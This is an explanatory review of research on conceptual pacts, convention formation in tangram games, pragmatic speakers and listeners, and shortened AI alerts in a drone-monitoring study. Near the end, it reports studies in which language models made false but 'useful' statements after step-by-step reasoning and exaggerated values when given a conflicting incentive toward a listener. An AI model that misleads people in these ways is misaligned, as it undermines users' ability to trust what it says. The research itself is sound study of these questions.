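When two people refer to the same thing repeatedly, they usually settle on a short name for it, an agreement psychologists call a conceptual pact. Researchers often study pacts with tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple shapes and have no standard names. Bingham (2026) notes in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* that pacts are specific to the pair who made them, so the same name can slow down or confuse a different partner.

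*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 pairs of people with 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents in a tangram game. The people eventually found the target in 99.8% of rounds and the agents in 95.0%. Near the end of a game, people used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while the agents still used about 90%. The agents wrote about 59 tokens per turn, compared with 7 for people. A person might say "the batman", while an agent described a "lime-green three-pronged crown" and then the rest of the shape.

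The agents in a pair used many of the same words because the same model was describing the same shapes at length, not because they had formed a pact. Wang and colleagues tested this by creating artificial pairs, matching rounds about the same figure from two different games, so the two speakers had never talked to each other. For people, about a fifth of turns in real games contained a shared expression, and such expressions were rare in the artificial pairs. For the agents, 98% of turns contained one in both the real games and the artificial pairs.

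This comparison somewhat favours people. The agents were not told to be brief. Their games also ended as soon as one of them leaked the target's label, so each figure came up 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. But people had already shortened their descriptions by the second mention, while the agents had hardly shortened theirs. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

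Other studies also find that models do not form conventions as people do, but they disagree on whether pairs of models improve at all. According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell (2025) found that human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds with tangrams, while five leading models, tested in pairs, formed no comparable conventions. According to *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), Jones and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models did improve over 50 rounds, as pairs of people did. Mixed pairs of one person and one model performed poorly, even when a prompt asked the model for more concise, humanlike descriptions. Two copies of a model are easy to match as speaker and listener, but their improvement evidently did not carry over to a human partner.

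### Training models to form conventions

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mentioned at length and later referred to more briefly. They used these examples to train two small open models, Gemma and Llama, to prefer the full wording at a first mention and the short wording afterwards.

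The test was a text-only game in which the speaker had to describe one of four everyday items, such as a dustpan, without using its name. Over six rounds, the trained Gemma shortened its messages by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and the trained Llama by 14%. The original models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not become more efficient, and their messages often got longer. Human speakers got down to 17 characters, excluding the 35.5% who kept changing their wording, apparently because they had misunderstood the instructions. The trained models' messages became shorter and more consistent, but the listener was GPT-4o-mini, so the test did not measure whether people would understand them.

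Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, did test human listeners, but they trained their speaker, a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, on simulated games. Each game had four images, each of which came up five times. In each round, the speaker produced four descriptions, and a listener model responded to each. Training taught the speaker to prefer the shortest description that worked over any that was longer or had failed. The speaker's input includes the earlier rounds, so it can adapt to them without simulating a listener when it speaks.

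Over the course of a game with photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter and people's success rose by about 15%. In games with tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. In the last round, people also responded faster to this speaker than to the comparison models.

Training for both success and brevity was necessary. A speaker trained only to succeed was understood more often, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over the game. When a speaker was trained only to be brief, a neural listener performed near chance with photographs. As with Wright and Suhr's speakers, the most successful speaker used more words, so penalizing length mainly improved efficiency.

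These results do not settle whether the speaker adapts to its partner. It might have learned to drop words whenever an image comes up again, whoever its partner is, which would also make messages shorter and more consistent. The artificial pairs of Wang and colleagues could help distinguish these explanations. If a speaker's short names depend on its partner, they should match that partner's earlier choices better than those of a stranger who has seen the same images.

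## Can people complete the short messages of an AI that reasons about them?

People can often work out what an AI has left unsaid, at least when they know what it is likely to mean and think of it as a partner. In a drone-monitoring game, participants found a matching problem after 95.3% of an assistant's shortened alerts and 97.9% of its full ones. However, the assistant knew exactly what each person had already heard. In an earlier experiment, people drew fewer inferences from an ambiguous message when they thought ChatGPT had sent it than when they thought an adult had.

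### What a short message asks of the listener

A speaker that leaves something out relies on the listener to supply it. The pragmatic listener L1 always supplies it by combining the words with its prior expectations. A real listener may lack the knowledge to do this, or may not try.

Suppose someone is watching four drones and hears "battery low". After a briefing, they give drone 3's battery a 60% chance of being the next problem and each of the other three batteries a 5% chance. The message rules out everything except batteries, so the probability that it refers to drone 3 rises to 0.60 / 0.75, or 80%. Someone with no briefing, who considers all four batteries equally likely, has a 25% chance of picking the right one. "Drone 3, battery low" works for both but takes longer to say.

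A speaker who sends a short message therefore assumes that the listener knows enough to fill in the rest and will use that knowledge. The second assumption is less certain when the speaker is a machine, because people may take a missing detail as a sign that the system has overlooked something.

Listeners stop drawing inferences from speakers they consider unreliable. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review experiments in which people followed instructions such as "pick up the tall cup". Listeners normally look sooner at a tall cup if there is also a short one, because they assume the speaker said "tall" for a reason. They showed no sign of this when they were told the speaker had a language impairment and the speaker mislabelled objects and kept adding redundant words. In a later experiment, the odd descriptions were enough to remove the effect even when listeners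 were told nothing about the speaker. These speakers were people, but users of models like GPT-4o, whose default descriptions consist mostly of words that don't help, may also learn not to read anything into the model's choice of words.

### The same message from ChatGPT and from a person

In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) directly tested whether people reason about a machine's choice of words. They showed 40 participants three objects and a one-word message, supposedly from ChatGPT, and asked them to divide 100 points among the objects according to how likely each was to be the one meant. In the key trials, the message might be "red" and the objects might include a red square and a red circle. Participants knew that the speaker could have said "circle" but had no word for "square", so the square was the better guess, as in the earlier example with squares and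 circles.

A literal listener would give the square 50 points, and L1 with α = 1 would give it 75. The table compares the results with those of an earlier experiment in which other participants believed the messages came from an adult or a four-year-old child.

| Supposed speaker | Average points for the better guess | Participants who explained the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 | 17 of 40 |
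| ChatGPT | 60.4 | 11 of 40 |
| Child | 56.8 | 6 of 40 |

Yet participants rated ChatGPT's ability to choose the best message at 4.05 out of 5 on average. Mayn and colleagues suggest that people may think ChatGPT can choose words for a listener's benefit without expecting it to do so. Alternatively, some participants may have understood the puzzle only when they read the explanation in the final questionnaire, just before giving the rating. Even when the speaker was supposedly an adult, 16 of 40 participants said they had guessed, so this kind of message is risky whoever sends it.

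The same study reviews earlier research on computer partners, which produced mixed results. Some experiments used instructions such as "give me the book on the right", where "right" could mean the speaker's right or the listener's. Duran and colleagues (2011) found that people took a computer's point of view more readily than another person's. Loy and Demberg (2023) found that people expected a computer to take theirs, especially a modern one. Loy and Demberg attribute the change to a growing belief that computers are competent.

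A partner's competence may matter less than a shared goal. Peña and colleagues (2023) found that people describing objects considered a human partner's view more than a computer's. The difference disappeared when the experimenters presented the computer as a collaborator with a shared goal.

### Alerts for four drones

In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested shortened messages under time pressure with 114 participants. Each participant watched a grid of 24 numbers, six for each of four drones, such as battery level, altitude and wind speed. The numbers changed every 2.25 seconds, and participants had to click any that became critical. Nothing flashed or changed colour, so they had to read the numbers or listen to a voice assistant. They played 20 scenes, each under 20 seconds long with three or four problems.

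Before each scene, participants got a briefing on some of the problems to come. It covered about 75% of the problems in half of the scenes and 30% in the other half. Fifty-six participants worked with a baseline assistant and 58 with a pragmatic planner.

The baseline named every problem in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. After that it could only beep. The planner had the same speaking time but used an extended form of RSA to decide which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail. It estimated what the participant believed, predicted how different sequences of alerts would change those beliefs, and chose the sequence that should make them most accurate about the current problems. In basic RSA the modeller sets the penalty for a long utterance, whereas here a long alert delayed the next one. Full alerts lasted 2.8 seconds on average and short ones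 1.7.

| Measure | Pragmatic planner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems detected after detailed briefings | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Problems detected after sparse briefings | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Scenes in which participants rated the assistant helpful | 92.9% | 83.8% |

The planner's overall advantage of 7.3 percentage points was statistically significant and was not simply the result of participants clicking more. It came mainly from the scenes with sparse briefings, where participants were also about half a second faster. After detailed briefings, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Simulations had instead predicted the largest gain for the listeners who knew most, because they could fill in the most missing information.

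Participants did not find the planner more demanding or frustrating than the baseline. Their ratings of its helpfulness held steady over the session, while ratings of the baseline declined. But opinions of the short alerts varied. One participant enjoyed working out the answers, and another felt that partial answers slowed them down.

The planner did not give people a more accurate picture of the scene afterwards. When participants marked the values they believed had been critical, the average error was about the same in both groups (difference −0.020, 95% confidence interval −0.089 to 0.048). They may have forgotten each problem after clicking on it, or never formed an overall picture. This is acceptable if people only need to react in time, but not if they must later explain what happened or hand over to a colleague.

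### Did people use what they knew?

After a short alert, participants' first click was correct 92.7% of the time. Das and colleagues estimate that someone relying on the words alone would have been right 29.0% of the time. Participants also reached a correct value about half a second sooner than after a full alert, measured from the start of the alert. Short alerts were 1.1 seconds shorter, but participants needed 0.6 seconds longer after the alert ended.

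The comparison between 95.3% and 97.9% somewhat favors the short alerts, because if two batteries were low, a click on either counted as a success after "battery low", while a full alert had only one right answer. When a short alert fitted just one critical value, participants caught it 88.8% of the time, compared with 97.3% for full alerts. That 8.5-point gap is probably a better estimate of how much accuracy drops when words are left out. But a short alert could also point to several problems at once, and when it fitted two, participants caught both 70% of the time.

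Besides using what they knew from the briefing, participants could work out what an alert left out by reading the numbers on the screen. A participant who heard "battery low", for example, could check the four battery readings. Das and colleagues found that, among the values an alert could refer to, participants had 58% higher odds of first clicking one they had expected to become critical, even after accounting for the number displayed. The briefing therefore helped, but much of the rise from 29.0% to 92.7% probably came from participants reading the display once the alert had narrowed down where to look.

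The framing may explain why these participants were more willing to draw inferences than those in the ChatGPT experiment. They learned that a "Mission Control" had given them and the assistant the same briefing, and that the assistant was there to help them. This fits Peña and colleagues' finding about shared goals. Participants did not rate the planner as more competent or trustworthy than the baseline, so people evidently don't need to think unusually well of an AI to complete its messages.

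### How much did the shorter wording contribute?

The planner and the baseline differed in which problems they announced, as well as in their wording. The planner alerted participants to 94.1% of the problems that their briefing had left out, compared with 38.3% for the baseline. The baseline had usually run out of speaking time when the last problems of a scene arose, and it announced none of them, while the planner announced 83.2%. Participants caught 89.5% of these late problems with the planner and 47.3% with the baseline.

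Das and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of problems, the timing and the wording all varied together, so their experiment cannot show that shorter wording caused the gain. A rough calculation suggests that shorter wording was not the main cause. Over the 20 scenes, the baseline used 120 units of speaking time for 40 messages, or three units each. The planner used 126 units for 49 messages, and could have fitted 42 full alerts into the same time. The briefings left out only about 34 of the roughly 70 problems, so a planner using full alerts might have covered nearly all of these, provided they did not come too close together.

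A better comparison would be a planner that chooses problems in the same way but always names them in full. The baseline here has the same weakness as the context-blind speakers in earlier sections, because it lacks information that the pragmatic speaker has, in this case about the listener instead of the distractors.

The planner also had an accurate estimate of what each participant knew, because the researchers decided what to tell participants and gave the planner that information. A deployed assistant would have to infer from behaviour what a person had noticed and remembered. In the invented example above, if the assistant wrongly assumes that someone received the briefing, their chance of understanding "battery low" is 25% rather than 80%. Das and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of the planner's estimate in a future experiment, which would show how large an error people can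 tolerate.

### Instructions that leave less to the listener

Reasoning about a listener can also lead a speaker to add words. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) gives an example in which a literal speaker told the walker only to go forward four times down a hallway. The pragmatic speaker also named the intersection where the walker should end up. Someone who miscounts or starts facing the wrong way can use that detail to recover.

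The method re-ranks 20 candidates for each sentence, one sentence at a time. A candidate gets a high score from the simulated listener if the listener would carry out the intended actions after reading it.

They tested the instructions in four simulated settings. In SAIL, people walked through virtual hallways. In the other three, they mixed coloured liquids in beakers (Alchemy), moved figures around (Scene) or rearranged abstract shapes (Tangrams). For each setting, three Mechanical Turk workers tried to follow the instructions for each of 50 action sequences. The table shows how often they reached the intended result.

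| Source of instructions | SAIL | Alchemy | Scene | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal speaker | 62.8% | 29.3% | 31.3% | 60.0% |
| Pragmatic speaker | 75.2% | 75.3% | 69.3% | 88.0% |
| People | 73.2% | 83.3% | 78.0% | 66.0% |

With 150 attempts per figure, the standard error of a difference is about 5 points, so the gains are clear in three settings and less certain in SAIL. The gains are larger than most of those in the reference games, perhaps because one unclear step can ruin a whole sequence. The pragmatic speaker did better than people on the tangram task. In one example, the literal speaker and a person both left out a shape's position, which the pragmatic speaker included.

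The pragmatic system uses more networks than the literal speaker, and combining networks often improves results by itself. To check whether this explained the pragmatic speaker's lead, Fried and colleagues repeated the test with ten networks in each system. The pragmatic speaker still led by 11 to 44 points. Much of the improvement would not have shown up in BLEU, which measures overlap with human wording. In SAIL and Alchemy, the pragmatic speaker scored lower on BLEU than the literal speaker, although people followed its instructions more successfully.

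These results are good evidence that people benefit from a speaker that anticipates their mistakes. They are weaker evidence about whether people will complete a machine's messages, because instructions with added detail require fewer inferences.

### Asking when a reference is unclear

A listener who cannot tell what a short message means can ask, if there is time. Whether to ask depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong and how long a mistake takes to fix. Suppose asking takes 3 seconds and fixing a mistake takes 10. If a guess has an 80% chance of being right, guessing loses an average of 2 seconds, so it is better not to ask. If the chance is 50%, guessing loses an average of 5 seconds, so asking saves time.

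Several studies from 2026 tested whether AI listeners ask questions at the right moments. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026), models had to identify one of three colour grids from a person's description and could ask a question if they were uncertain. GPT-5-mini asked about 6% of the easiest items and 17% of the harder ones. It tended to ask about items it was more likely to get wrong. When it had no option to ask, it was right on 91% of all items, but on only 71% of those it asked about when it could.

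Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked questions more often, on 24% of items, but about equally often on easy and hard ones. Only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task. The rest included requests such as "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?", from which the speaker cannot tell what is unclear. One of the researchers answered all 116 questions, but the answers did not seem to help the model. Its accuracy on those items went from 78% to 74%, a change that could be chance.

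Models also tend to answer too soon. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, treat a question as useful only if the answer will narrow down the candidates. A small component they added to a language model tracks which objects are still possible and decides whether to ask or answer. It chose the right number of questions more consistently than models trained with two reinforcement-learning methods. *AQuA* (2026) adds a third option for questions about images. If only a few interpretations are possible, the model can answer for each of them.

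An AI must describe its choice clearly enough for a person to notice a mistake. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it from 24 similar ones. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7%. The AI often just repeated the person's vague description, so someone who had asked for "the pink piece" could not tell which pink piece it had taken.

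They then showed recorded turns to 210 people who, in most conditions, could not see the AI's board. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of wrong placements. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about the wrong ones, people accepted 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of correct ones. But the researchers had added the doubts themselves, knowing which placements were wrong. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the doubts went, they could do more harm than good, because that uncertainty was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors. A poor internal listener creates the same problem, since the model cannot warn people about mistakes it does not detect.

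### When the most helpful message is not true

*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) points out that informing the listener in a reference game is equivalent to getting the listener to act correctly, because only one action earns a reward. The paper introduces a game called signaling bandits, in which every action has some value and the speaker can give only partial information.

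Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, used a version in which a guide helps a tourist choose a mushroom. Each colour and texture adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's value. They score a message u by

score(u) = λ · usefulness(u) + (1 − λ) · honesty(u)

Usefulness is the average value of what the tourist would choose after hearing the message. Honesty is 1 for a true message and −1 for a false one. λ is the weight on usefulness, from 0 to 1.

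Suppose the tourist has to choose between a red mushroom with spots, worth 1, and a plain blue one, worth −2. The guide can comment only on the spots, which add 1 to a mushroom's value. If the guide says that spots add 1, a tourist who follows the model's choice rule (with its sensitivity to value set at 1) picks the better mushroom 73% of the time. If the guide says that spots add 2, the tourist picks it 88% of the time. The exaggeration is false but more useful, because it raises the average value of the tourist's choice from 0.19 to 0.64. It has the higher combined score when λ is above 0.82.

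Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) found in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* that when truth and usefulness conflicted, participants weighed one against the other instead of always putting the same one first. With language models, Liu and colleagues found that reasoning step by step could shift the balance towards usefulness. When models could choose any message, the estimated λ rose from 0.68 to 0.90 for Llama 2 Chat and from 0.50 to 0.85 for Mixtral Instruct, and most models made more false statements. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo stayed truthful throughout, with λ near one third. Often a true message was just as useful as a false one, as in the example above, where the speaker can say that blue subtracts 2 instead of exaggerating the spots.

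These models are old, and newer ones may balance truth and usefulness differently. Still, the result shows that more reasoning about a listener does not by itself make a speaker more honest. A speaker may also have goals besides truth and usefulness. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits models' choices with an RSA speaker that also weighs the listener's feelings and how the speaker comes across.

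### When the speaker wants a different outcome

The guide and the tourist want the same mushroom, but a sales assistant may want a customer to spend more than is good for them. Choosing words for their effect is then no longer the same as choosing the most informative ones. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a standard economic model of this conflict. The speaker sees a number between 0 and 1, and the listener has to guess it from the speaker's message. The listener wants the guess to be exact, but the speaker wants it to be too high by an amount b.

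If the listener believed every number, the speaker would exaggerate, and a listener who expects this would stop taking the numbers at face value. In theory, the speaker can credibly communicate only a range, and each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it. When b is 0.12, only two ranges fit, 0 to 0.26 and 0.26 to 1. The listener guesses the midpoint of the range, which is 0.13 for the lower one and 0.63 for the upper one. A speaker who sees exactly 0.26 wants a guess of 0.38, which is equally far from both midpoints, so the speaker gains nothing by lying about the range.

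The language models instead mostly stated the true number plus b. When b was 0.12, their messages averaged 0.82 on a scale where 1 means the message fully reveals the number. The theoretical maximum is 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff or to be honest made almost no difference. When a prompt gave the number of ranges, the stronger reasoning models often stated a correct range, so they could follow the strategy but did not do so without that hint.

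The receiver in this test was a statistical procedure that had learned from many messages and could correct for the exaggeration. A person who knew the speaker's bias could subtract it too. But someone who assumed that the speaker shared their goal, as listeners in reference games rightly do, would accept the number as accurate and guess 0.12 too high every time.
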